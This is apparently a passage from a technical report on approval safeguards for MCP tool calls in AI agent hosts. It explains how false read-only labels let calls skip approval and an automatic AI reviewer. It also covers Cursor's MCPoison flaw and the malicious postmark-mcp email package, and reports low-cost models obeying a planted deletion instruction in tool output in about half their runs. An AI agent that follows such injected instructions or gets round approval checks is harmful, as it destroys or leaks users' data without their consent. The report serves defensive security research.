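Hosts that never ask for approval have no approval rule to subvert. Some of these hosts have narrower checks that miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for example, asks only about certain shell commands and about files that hold passwords. Others leave the decision to developers. Cline warns in its developer documentation that any tool not listed in a policy is enabled and approved automatically. Of the 16 SDKs, 12 offer either an approval option or a point where developers can insert their own check, but none has approval switched on by default. In a test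 of four of these SDKs, a tool returned text containing a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four of five low-cost models followed the instruction in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never did in 240.

Hosts that always ask are the most resistant to a false label, although the person may still approve a deletion that the dialog doesn't show, as with `search_notes`. Only two of the 41 hosts are known to drop the question because of a label. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post describes controlling confirmation prompts as the most common use of labels. That may be true of the hosts that use labels, but the great majority in this sample ignore them when deciding whether to ask, and a destructive label doesn't affect that decision in 39 of the 41.

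The sample has an important bias, since it includes only open-source projects. The study separately checked the documentation of seven closed-source applications: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Devin Desktop, Junie, Kiro and LM Studio. Adding these reduces the share of application pairs with no approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. Since 60.7% of 25 and 47.5% of 32 both come to about 15.2, the seven add almost nothing to the unapproved total, so practically all of them ask for approval by default. That is encouraging, because several of them are very widely used. However, this finding relies on the companies' descriptions of their products, not on a reading of the code.

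Other closed-source hosts also ask for approval, though some don't ask about every call. ChatGPT's developer mode relies on the read-only label to decide when to ask, as described earlier. GitHub says that its Copilot CLI runs read-only operations such as searches automatically and requires approval for tools that can modify the system. A user of Google's Antigravity reports in the forum thread *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?* that it asks every time it calls a tool from the user's own server.

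A larger survey of hosts had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected from GitHub 1,723 open-source client applications with at least ten stars and had a language model classify the controls in their code. Of the 1,714 applications they could classify, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user answers. More (77.2%) let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, which controls what the agent may use but not any particular call. Neither control was present in 20.0% of applications. When the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen applications, their own classifications matched the model's in 96.5% of cases.

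Of the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues examined, eight (32%) ask by a fixed rule. The two results are close, but they measure different things. Majeed and colleagues recorded whether the code contains an approval step, and Yao and colleagues recorded whether it operates by default. For example, Majeed and colleagues cite 5ire as an application that asks before each call, with a choice of always, never or once, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The code may have changed between the two readings, or the step may exist but be switched off. If other applications are like 5ire, 37.2% overstates how often a new user will be asked for approval.

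### The rules in Codex CLI and VS Code

Codex CLI has several approval modes. A person can set one for a whole server or, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, for a single tool. The table combines the default rule that Yao and colleagues read in the code with the `writes` mode, which OpenAI added in July 2026. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the added mode.

| Labels on the tool | `auto` (default) | `writes` | `prompt` |
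|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive, whatever else it has | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only and not destructive | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Not read-only, but non-destructive and closed-world | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Not read-only, non-destructive and open-world | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| No labels | Asks | Asks | Asks |

*Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's current documentation, supports the general scheme. It says that MCP calls need approval "based on their tool annotations or configured approval mode". The first row is the precedence rule described earlier.

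The entry for unlabelled tools in `auto` mode is less certain. Vaughan writes that these tools run without the user being asked, which contradicts the reading by Yao and colleagues. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can ask about connector tools that "advertise side effects", but does not say what happens when a tool advertises nothing. The older Codex function discussed earlier did not treat a missing destructive label as true, so Vaughan may be describing that version. Yao and colleagues provide the better evidence because they traced the code more recently and directly. The disagreement matters because more than half of all tools in Afsar's random sample of local servers had no labels.

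The two accounts of `writes` also differ on where it applies. Vaughan presents it as a mode for MCP integrations in general. OpenAI's sample configuration offers it for apps (OpenAI's name for connectors), but OpenAI's page on MCP servers doesn't list it among the supported values. Where `writes` applies, a person must approve each call that might change something, whereas under `auto` their first approval can cover later calls in the same session.

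In Codex, a false label can also let a call bypass a second safeguard. Users can have an AI agent, called an automatic reviewer, answer approval requests in their place. The reviewer looks for problems such as destructive actions and attempts to send data out, but it examines only actions that already need approval. If `search_notes` has a false read-only label, its calls don't need approval, so they never reach the reviewer. The same sample configuration has a setting that blocks every tool with a destructive label in a given app, but it wouldn't block a tool that deletes notes and is labeled non-destructive.

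In VS Code, whether a person is asked depends first on the session's permission level. The levels in this table come from VS Code's documentation. The two exemptions, for read-only tools and sandboxed servers, come from Yao and colleagues' reading of the code.

| Situation | What VS Code does |
|---|---|
| "Allow all" level, or the Autopilot mode | Runs every call |
| "Assisted" level | A language model judges each call, and the person decides on those it doesn't approve |
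| "Manual" level (default), and the person has approved the tool or its whole server in advance | Runs the call |
| "Manual" level, tool labelled read-only | Runs the call |
| "Manual" level, server running in a sandbox | Runs the call |
| "Manual" level, any other tool, including one without labels | Asks |

VS Code's page on approvals explains the levels in detail but doesn't mention the exemption for read-only labels. A careful reader could therefore expect to be asked about `search_notes` and not be. Anyone who wants to be asked every time can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. According to the page, that tool will then always require manual approval.

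When VS Code does show an approval dialog, the person can't edit an ordinary tool's inputs there. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, they must reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

VS Code can relay elicitation questions, so a server that asks them has a second chance to reach the person. But according to the documentation, Autopilot automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. If these include questions from servers, even a fail-closed server could receive a yes that no person gave. Codex users can instead have elicitation questions rejected automatically, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

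### If every host asked unless a label said "safe"

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts and worked out whether the call would have to wait for a person. The call would not have to wait in 60.7% of pairs with applications and 74.9% of pairs with all hosts. These figures are close to the shares of hosts that never ask, 64% and 78%, because the server asked the person in only 3.3% of pairs where the host had no approval step. The researchers then calculated what would happen under three other arrangements.

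| Arrangement | Destructive, runs unapproved: applications | Destructive, runs unapproved: all hosts | Destructive, server refuses: applications | Not destructive, person asked: applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 74.9% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
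| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Even if every host supported elicitation, little would change, because most destructive tools never use it. If every tool failed closed, refusing to run when it couldn't ask a person, unapproved calls would end, but mostly because the tools would become unusable, since most hosts can't relay the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all hosts, the server would refuse a call that the person had approved in the host's own dialog, because the server can't see that approval. The study suggests letting hosts declare to servers that they obtain a person's approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked.

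The third arrangement has by far the best balance. Under it, a host asks before every call unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive. The host also asks about tools without labels, as the protocol's cautious defaults imply. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that have one of these labels and whose servers don't require a person's answer. The figure is the same for applications as for all hosts because every host would follow the same rule.

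This remainder is in effect an estimate of mislabelling. The study assumes honest servers, so the estimate covers labels that are wrong through carelessness or a different understanding of the words, and only those that would stop a host from asking a person. It may be too high for two reasons. First, the human audit showed that the coding models counted some reversible actions as destructive, and a supplier who labels the renaming of a project as non-destructive has made no mistake. Second, the study defines "destructive" more broadly than the schema does, so it counts an email tool labelled non-destructive in the 5.4% although the label is correct under the schema. A host should still ask before running such a tool, but the fault lies in a host rule that relies on that label. Codex would ask about the email tool if it were also labelled open-world, and a host that exempted only read-only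 tools would ask in any case.

The figure may also be too low because it covers only tools that the extractor flagged. Adding the destructive tools it missed raises the unapproved share across all hosts to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the study had no labels for tools that the extractor never found and assumed they had none. A host following the rule would ask about an unlabelled tool, so the calculation counts all of these tools as safe, including any that actually have a false reassuring label.

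Neither figure applies to a malicious supplier, who can simply label every tool read-only. Under current defaults, that is enough to run a call without asking a person in 18 of the 25 applications: the 16 that never ask, plus Codex CLI and VS Code. If every application adopted the rule, it would be enough in all 25. The six that now ask regardless of the label would become easier to deceive. They would also stop asking about the tools that honest suppliers mislabel, which make up the 5.4%. The rule would therefore greatly improve oversight in hosts that never ask but weaken it in those that always ask, unless they apply it only to servers they have independent reason to trust.

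### The cost in questions

More questions would also interrupt harmless work. Among tools that the extractor had flagged but the coders judged not destructive, the share of application pairs where the person is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Across all hosts, it would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%.

These percentages describe tools that looked suspicious enough to flag, not harmless tools in general. The extractor passed over most tools whose names begin with "get" or "list", which may have read-only labels more often. The percentages also give each pair equal weight, however often people use the tool. An agent that performs a hundred searches and one deletion will produce few questions if the search tool has a read-only label, and about a hundred if it has none. The second case must be common, since around half the tools in the registry studies described earlier have no labels.

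The Antigravity user has this problem with a tool that only logs interactions. The agent calls it frequently, the host asks for approval each time, and the user writes that this makes autonomous work in the background impossible. People in that position look for a way to turn the requests off, and many hosts provide one. In VS Code, choosing "Allow all" from a menu beside the chat box turns off requests for deletions as well as searches. Requiring approval for nearly every action can therefore lead people to turn off all the requests. The study records whether a host requires a decision by default, but not whether people keep that default or read the requests.

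Whether extra questions are worthwhile depends on how often the host already asks. If it never asks, even an inattentive user will stop some unwanted deletions once it starts, and the drawbacks are mainly time and irritation. If it already asks about everything, exempting tools with reliable read-only labels could improve attention to the remaining questions. Accurate labels from known suppliers would help most here, because they reduce questions about searches without removing questions about deletions. More often, hosts ask fewer questions by remembering an earlier approval. This requires no label, but it is safe only if the tool keeps doing what it did when the person approved it.

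## How often tools do something their descriptions leave out

Remembering an approval also makes sense only if the person understood the tool when they approved it, and that understanding usually comes from the tool's definition. In June 2026, a team at Fudan University tested whether tools' definitions match their code. Their paper, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers.

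### What counts as an inconsistency

The study treats a tool as a pair (D, C). D is the tool's name, input format and description, and C is its code. Φ stands for what the tool does for its user and Ψ for its effects on the environment. Each has a claimed version, which a reader would gather from D, and an actual version, which follows from C. A tool is inconsistent when

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

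Any difference in function counts as an inconsistency, whether the tool does less or more than its description suggests. For effects, only omissions from the description count, so a description that mentions deletions the code never makes will pass. The condition on effects matters more for approval because it closely matches the earlier test of danger, which is whether the tool has an effect that the person could not have learned about from its definition.

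The team distinguishes seven types of inconsistency and illustrates them with an imaginary file-search tool.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
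| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search term to an outside server |

Four of the seven types are mismatches of function, and the other three are undeclared side effects. The two groups are hard to separate. An undisclosed search of cloud storage, for example, also sends the search term to an outside company.

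### Two opposed prompts and an arbiter

The team's program, DCIChecker, finds the function that runs when the model calls a tool and collects the other project functions this function relies on, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that could have side effects, such as using the network or starting other programs. It never runs the code or analyzes external libraries, so it may miss some effects.

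Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, then compares the description with this code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If its answers differ, even if only on the type of inconsistency, it gets a third prompt to weigh both arguments and decide.

The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a test on 400 real tools, 197 were inconsistent with their descriptions. The reported accuracy figures imply that the prompt about consistency, used alone, flagged only 97 tools and missed more than half of the inconsistent ones. The prompt about inconsistency flagged 250 and missed none, but 53 of those were false alarms. The arbiter had to settle 153 of the 400. A host that asked a model whether a tool matched its description could therefore miss many mismatches.

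The 400 tools were 200 that DCIChecker had passed and 200 that it had flagged. Two authors checked each one by hand, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses. The Fudan team therefore reports that 96.0% of the flagged tools were really inconsistent (precision) and that DCIChecker flagged 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (recall).

The precision should hold for the whole sample, but the recall is too high, because DCIChecker passed about eight tools in the whole sample for every one it flagged. Five misses in 200 is 2.5%, or about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed. By that estimate, DCIChecker found about 83% of the inconsistent tools. Because the estimate rests on only five misses, the true number missed could be from about 120 to 870.

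The team also tested DCIChecker on 280 artificial inconsistencies, 40 of each type. It caught 119 of the 120 undeclared side effects but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions. A language model drafted these examples and a person chose the best ones, so they may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

### From 1,907 inconsistent tools to about 470

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030, which is 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those with descriptions. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35.0% of all servers. Just 183 of these servers, each with three or more flagged tools, accounted for 60.3% of the cases.

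One tool in ten doesn't match its description, but many of these tools do nothing that a person approving tool calls would object to. Mismatches of function make up 75.2% of the cases, and the most common type, overclaiming, accounts for 35.4%. If a tool claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones, the person gets a poor answer, but the tool does nothing they didn't approve. The other 24.8% of cases, about 470 tools or 2.5% of the sample, mainly involve undeclared side effects.

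The 2.5% is a rough guide to the danger. It may be too high because it includes tools that merely use a lot of disk space or processing power, which few people would want to be asked about. But it may also be too low, because the study counts each tool once, under its main type, so some tools with undeclared effects are among the 75.2%. For example, a tool that deletes files but is described only as a search tool may count as a misclaimed function. Counting every type except overclaiming gives about 1,230 tools, or 6.4%, and some overclaims are dangerous too.

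These figures are also shares of tools, not of calls. Someone with 40 connected tools would have, on average, one with a mainly undeclared side effect. If such tools cluster on certain servers, as inconsistent tools generally do, most people would have none and a few would have several.

### An order, a salary query and a PDF

Three of the eight real tools the team describes in detail are directly relevant to approval. The team lists overclaiming first and a side effect second for all three, so they probably fall outside the 24.8%.

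One of them submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, the user has to approve each order in a confirmation prompt, but the code submits orders without one. Someone who relied on the description might approve the tool for a whole session, expecting to confirm each order, and the agent could then trade without further approval. In a host that never prompts the user, even the first order would go through without review. The supplier may have been thinking of the host's own dialog, as the author of the QGIS server was. If so, the description is accurate only in some hosts. Correct labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because MCP has no label for whether a tool requests confirmation before acting.

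According to its description, the database tool runs queries "safely" on a database of salaries. Its code accepts any command in SQL, the standard language for databases, without checking it, and makes any changes permanent. "Safely" is vague, but a person could reasonably take it to mean that a query won't change anyone's salary. Approving each call would help, because the dialog shows the SQL command, and someone who knows SQL can tell a lookup from a deletion. If they approved the whole session, they would see only the first command. If the supplier had also labelled the tool read-only, VS Code would show no dialog by default.

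The PDF tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Markdown is a simple text format, and OCR software reads text from images. An approval dialog with only the tool's name and inputs would not show the upload, so a person could send a contract or a medical letter to an unknown company while believing it had stayed on their computer. A read-only label might still be correct, since the upload doesn't change the original file.

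The study classifies this description as a false claim that the conversion happens locally. But "local" could refer only to where the file is stored, in which case the description is incomplete, not false. The person's file leaves the computer under either reading, but the number of descriptions counted as false or as incomplete depends on how the judge interprets wording like this.

### How honest suppliers get descriptions wrong

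Carelessness can cause all of these mismatches. A programmer may add an upload later and forget to mention it in the description, or may describe a feature before building it and then never build it.

If a programmer doesn't provide a tool description, the Python software kit for MCP uses the function's docstring, an explanatory note in the code that programmers normally write for each other. If there is no docstring either, the tool has no description. The Fudan team suggests that some developers don't realise this, which may explain many of the 2,170 missing descriptions.

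Suppliers also copy text and reuse templates. One tool in the study is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, which suggests that someone copied the description from another tool. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common type of inconsistency. Wrong labels can spread the same way. The publisher that dominated Trofimov and Novikov's census had 1,274 servers, and if their labels come from a template, one wrong default could affect thousands of tools.

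Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, call the general habit "code-first, description-last". Of the 10,831 servers they examined, 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 left out what a tool returns. They also found that when several servers could do the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But models can't see the code, so they might choose a server just as often if its well-written description covered a feature that doesn't exist. Suppliers therefore have more reason to make descriptions appealing than to make them accurate.

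A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the supplier meant to deceive. The Fudan study opens with a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer might want to improve recommendations or track users' locations, and the code could be identical either way. The missing prompt in the order tool could also be an unfinished feature or a trap. A dishonest supplier has good reason to make a deception look like a common mistake. For this reason, the researchers avoid attributing malice to individual suppliers. A host that finds a mismatch should restrict the tool without waiting to establish a motive.

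### MCPDiff's count of 10,240 servers

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) presented an earlier program called MCPDiff. It uses language models to list the features in a server's code and in its documentation, such as the README file that introduces a software project. It then calculates how many of the features in the code also appear in the documentation. It ignores overclaims, which are features that appear only in the documentation.

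| Match | Code features that the documentation covers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The partial and rare matches together make up 13.6% of servers. This figure can't be compared directly with the Fudan team's 35%, for two reasons. The 35% counts every server with at least one inconsistent tool, and MCPDiff examines documentation for the whole project, while DCIChecker examines the definitions that the model receives.

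This difference affects which approvals are at risk. Li and colleagues discuss `longport-mcp`, a server that provides access to a trading service but whose documentation omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. If the server offers these as clearly named tools, someone who approves each call will still see `submit_order` in the dialog. The risk is to someone who read the documentation, installed the server and approved all its tools at once. The same is true of `zerops-mcp`, whose documentation describes read-only access to GitHub although its code includes a function that changes user information.

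Popularity is a poor guide to which servers have complete documentation. Partial and rare matches made up 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and 24.8% (26 of 105) of those with at least 1,000. Larger projects probably have more functions for a README to leave out. Rare matches, the worst rating, were less common in the more popular group, with two among the 105 servers.

MCPDiff's results are weaker evidence than DCIChecker's because Li and colleagues report no test of MCPDiff's accuracy. The Fudan team found no usable public version, so they rebuilt it from the published method. Their copy detected only 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their real-world test. Some of the misses were overclaims, which MCPDiff ignores by design, but the copy also missed 14 of the 40 artificial tools that changed something without disclosing it.

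### Checking labels against code

Neither program tests labels. Suppose the description of `search_notes` says that it deletes duplicates, but the tool is labeled read-only. DCIChecker would pass it, and by default VS Code would still run it without asking. A tool with an incomplete description can also have accurate labels. The 2.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels are false.

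There seems to be no published study that checks labels against code for tools of every kind. The closest is *When Neither Side Confirms*, which found that 5.4% of destructive tools could run unapproved because of a reassuring label. That figure covers only tools the coders judged destructive, so it can't show how often a read-only label is false on a tool that makes harmless changes or uploads a file.

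Security scanners have begun to check labels automatically. *mcpscan cli* has a rule that flags a read-only or non-destructive label if the tool's code can write files, run commands, use the network or send SQL to a database. The rule would catch some false labels, but it could also flag many accurate ones, because some programs use the network and SQL just to read data.

Another approach is to run the tool and see what changes. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models use tools, does this with 128 simulated functions. It classifies a function as a write if any successful call changed the stored data, and otherwise as a read. This gives 49 writes and 79 reads. Testing real tools this way would require a safe copy of the data. The method would catch the hidden deletions by `search_notes` if the test notes included duplicates, but comparing files alone would miss the PDF upload.

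Labels that mark a tool as destructive are harder to test in this way, because people and models can disagree about what counts as destruction. In CAREFUL-Bench, two human raters disagreed with two models on three functions. Only the humans considered removing an empty folder destructive, and only the models considered overwriting a file's content and filing a support ticket destructive.

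## Cursor's one-time approval of server settings

Checking a tool's description against its code is useful only as long as the same code keeps running. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported that the code editor Cursor could start a completely different program in place of an approved server without asking the user again. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers named it "MCPoison", but unlike tool poisoning, it involves neither a malicious description nor a mistake by the model.

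### What Cursor asked and what it remembered

A Cursor project can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server and, optionally, arguments for that command. Teams often keep this file in the project's shared repository so that everyone gets the same servers. Anyone who can edit the repository can therefore edit the entries.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, tested what happened when a server entry changed after approval. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first appeared, then tied the approval to the entry's name and never checked the command or arguments again.

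Suppose a project has an entry called `notes`, which starts the invented note-keeping server. A developer opens the project and approves the entry when prompted. A month later, someone edits the entry so that `notes` starts another program. Once the developer's copy of the project updates, Cursor runs the new program without another approval because the entry's name hasn't changed. It does so again each time the developer opens the project.

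The later safeguards can't make up for this. A local server is an ordinary program with the same access to the computer as the person who starts it, and it can act as soon as it launches, before the model has called any tool. A dialog before each tool call would come too late, and so would a check of the tool definitions, because the host has to start the server to get them.

### Dates, versions and severity

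Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), appeared on 1 August and lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. "Server definitions" here refers to the settings, not the tool definitions that a server publishes. The record cites Cursor's advisory, which The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes. According to the advisory, an attacker could modify "an already trusted MCP configuration file" in a shared repository or on the person's own machine.

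Check Point published its full report on 5 August. It noted that the release notes for version 1.3 didn't specifically mention the flaw, so users who relied on them would not have learned that their earlier approvals covered more than they appeared to.

The record rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 8.8, according to GCVE's copy. Both scores count as high, and they differ only in the access an attacker is assumed to need beforehand, which is high privileges for the 7.2 and low privileges for the 8.8. Either assumption can be reasonable, since some teams let only a few people edit a repository and others let dozens.

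The security company Tenable says that nobody used the flaw against real users before it became public. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in its assessment of 4 August, but that was a day before Check Point published the details, so the assessment doesn't cover later attacks.

### How the fix changed the rule

Let e₀ be the entry that the person approved and e₁ the entry that the host finds later. Let k(e) be the part of an entry that the host compares. The host asks again only if

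k(e₁) ≠ k(e₀)

Before version 1.3, k(e) was only the entry's name. Charikov and colleagues found that after the fix, Cursor asked for approval again whenever an entry changed, even by an added space, so k(e) had in effect become the entry's full text.

Anything not included in k(e) can change without Cursor asking the person again. An approval tied to a name therefore covers anything that is later given that name, including programs written after the person agreed.

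Comparing the full text produces some needless questions, but Cursor then needs no rule for which edits matter. In *MCP Config Swap*, the security tester Elliot Belt suggests a slightly looser check for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code would store a fingerprint of the command, arguments, environment variables, web address and connection type, so extra spaces between the fields would be ignored. Belt also suggests showing the person what has changed. That would help, because someone who sees a familiar question again may assume that the host failed to save the first answer.

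Cursor later stopped announcing changed entries. In *Enable MCP Notifiat*, a thread on Cursor's forum from early 2026, James_Swirhun reported that version 2.3.41 showed a notification after an edit to a project's server file, but version 2.4.22 disabled the server without a message. Cursor replied that it had temporarily removed the notification to reduce "popup spam" at startup. This fails closed, because the changed server doesn't run until the user enables it. But without a notification, the user may not know why a tool has disappeared or that its settings need another look.

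Even if a host stores the approved settings exactly and detects every later edit, the person may have approved something they never saw. According to the NVD, the US vulnerability database, Cursor 1.3 also fixed an installation dialog that displayed a command without its arguments. That omission can hide almost everything the person needs to check. In an example from VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the command is only `npx`, a general program for fetching and running packages, and the arguments name the package to run. A few months later, OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) recorded another flaw, in Cursor 1.7.28 and below, that let a specially made installation link conceal the command from the person accepting it.

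### What an approval can be attached to

A server's settings are one of several things that a host can treat as approved.

| Object of approval | What the host compares later | What can change without a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | The folder's location | Every file in it, including entries for new servers |
| Server name | The name | The command, the address, the tools and their code |
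| Server settings | The command, arguments and address | The code that the command fetches or the address leads to, and the tool definitions |
| Tool definition | The name, description, input format and labels | The code behind the definition |
| Code version | The exact program | What the outside services it contacts do, and the inputs that the model sends |
| Single call | Nothing, because the approval ends with the call | What the code does with the approved inputs |

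A row in the table doesn't necessarily include the protections of the row above it. A host that records only tool definitions won't detect it if someone replaces the whole program with another that publishes the same definitions, and a host that records only settings won't detect changes to the definitions. Claude Code, for instance, fetches a new tool list when a server announces a change, according to Anthropic's documentation. A host has to compare both settings and definitions to detect both kinds of change.

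The same settings can also run different code over time. The `npx` example in the VS Code reference requests the "latest" version of its package, so the program can change with each release. Belt mentions a similar case, in which an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package that an approved entry already uses. His proposed fingerprint would not detect this, because the command and arguments would stay the same. Naming an exact version in the settings would solve much of this problem, but only for local servers.

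Sometimes the settings file doesn't determine the server's address. Claude Code lets a team write a variable in the project file and set its value on each machine. Two developers with identical files can then connect to different servers, and comparing only the file's text would not reveal a change to one of those values.

### How other hosts treat changed settings

Belt found the name-only rule in two versions of Claude Code from early 2026, 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. When a person approved a server in a project's file, Claude Code added the server's name to a list and afterwards checked only whether the name was on it. People could also approve all of a project's servers at once, including any added later.

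According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code asks before using a project's servers in interactive sessions, and users can reset their earlier choices with a command. Claude Code also prevents a downloaded project from approving its own servers before the user has trusted the folder. It is less clear whether Claude Code now asks again when an entry is edited. In non-interactive runs, it loads the project's servers without asking, so an edited entry needs no approval.

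VS Code has moved in the opposite direction from Cursor. In June 2026, it still showed a trust dialog when the configuration of a project's own servers changed. According to its current reference, those servers now inherit Workspace Trust, the editor's general decision about whether to trust a folder, and only servers from other sources get a separate decision. GitHub (2026) lists improvements to Workspace Trust among the June releases, including an option to browse a new folder safely before trusting it.

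| Host | What the approval is attached to | After an edit to the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, since version 1.3 | The full entry | The server needs approval again; in early 2026 it stayed disabled without a notification |
| Claude Code, as Belt tested it | The server's name | No new question |
| VS Code, a project's own servers | The folder | No separate question while the folder is trusted |
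| VS Code, servers from other sources | The server | A new question, according to the June 2026 documentation |
| Zed | The folder | Trust in the folder continues after a restart |

The code editor Zed also blocks a project's servers until the person trusts the project's folder. This protects people well when they first open an unfamiliar project. VS Code opens new folders in a restricted mode that disables agents, and its security guide tells people to check the commands of any MCP servers before trusting a project. However, that advice covers only the initial decision to trust the project, and the project's files may change later.

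Folder trust can also extend beyond one project because, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, trusting a folder covers all its subfolders. If a developer trusts the folder where they keep all their work, a project they download into it next year will be trusted automatically. Trust then depends on the folder's location, as approval in Cursor depended on the name `notes`, but it covers many more programs.

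In VS Code, anyone who edits a project's server file can influence both which program runs and whether the user is asked to approve its tool calls. The file can set a server to run in a sandbox, and VS Code automatically approves tool calls to sandboxed servers. The same file sets which folders the server may write to and which internet domains it may contact.

### Whose responsibility are shared files?

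Belt reported Claude Code's name-only rule to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". By his account, the company reasoned that anyone who can change a project's server file already has significant trust within the project, and that a person who trusts a project also trusts that its files won't be tampered with. On this reasoning, server approval isn't meant to guard against hostile changes to those files.

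A good practical argument supports this. People who can edit a project's settings can usually edit its code too, and developers regularly run that code. If the `notes` entry starts a script stored in the project, an attacker could leave the entry alone and change the script. Even under its strict rule, Cursor would not prompt for approval again, because the rule compares the entry and not the files it refers to.

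Belt accepts that the risk depends on who can change the project. He replies that reviewers often overlook settings files, that open-source projects take contributions from many people, and that a single comparison would fix the problem. He also points out that Cursor's flaw received a CVE number. This point is weaker, because the number shows that Cursor treated the behaviour as a flaw, but another company can still decide that it isn't one.

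The strongest argument against the name-only rule is that a person who agrees to a dialog displaying a command can reasonably believe they have approved that command. A host that treats trust in the folder as sufficient doesn't need to request approval for individual servers, and VS Code no longer does so for a project's own servers. If a host does request approval, that approval should expire when the command changes. Otherwise, the person may think the host is still checking a command that it checked only once.

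The appeal to team responsibility also deals mainly with attackers. A well-meaning colleague might change the note-keeping server's address to another company's, and everyone's notes would go to that company. The colleague is allowed to edit the file, but the other developers may still want to know before they send anything. Asking for approval again would add little in a small team that reviews every edit, but it may be the only notice people get in a large open-source project where they download updates without reading them.

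Since 31 October 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code has applied centrally managed settings from Anthropic's service for company accounts without asking the user to approve them. Instead, it verifies the stored copy and refuses it if verification fails. This makes sense where an administrator is responsible for the contents. A shared project file may have no such administrator, and checking that the file came from the repository would not help if the harmful edit was made there.

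## The postmark-mcp email server, which changed in an update

In September 2025, an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through the commercial email service Postmark, began sending a blind copy of users' messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had been harmless. Comparing server settings would not have caught the change. The security company Koi found it and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

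### Two days of harmless versions

Postmark had its own MCP server, with public code on GitHub, but says it had not published that server on npm, the public library from which JavaScript developers install packages. Someone else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp. The copy still listed the original author, so anyone who checked the name would have found a real Postmark employee who had nothing to do with the package.

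Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version, 1.0.0, to 15 September. According to The Hacker News, the first harmful version, 1.0.16, came out on 17 September. The last version Snyk noted, 1.0.18, appeared the same day. The tool was therefore harmless for about two days, which is little time for it to have become part of developers' daily work, as Koi writes it did while working flawlessly for 15 versions.

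Koi asked the developer for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm without replying. Koi published its findings on 25 September. A day later came OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, which also dates the change to version 1.0.16. Deleting the package from npm did not remove installed copies, which kept sending email and copying it until users uninstalled them.

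### The same dialog before and after

The tool's definition does not seem to have changed. Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, a line in the `sendEmail` tool's code that added the blind copy. The definition consisted of the tool's name and eight input fields, such as the recipient, the subject and the text. It had no description of the tool, no labels and no field for blind copies. The server also reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0. In the earlier notation, D₁ = D₀ but B₁ ≠ B₀.

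Suppose an agent wants to email a customer about an unpaid invoice, and the host asks the person to approve that one call.

| | Version 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.18 |
|---|---|---|
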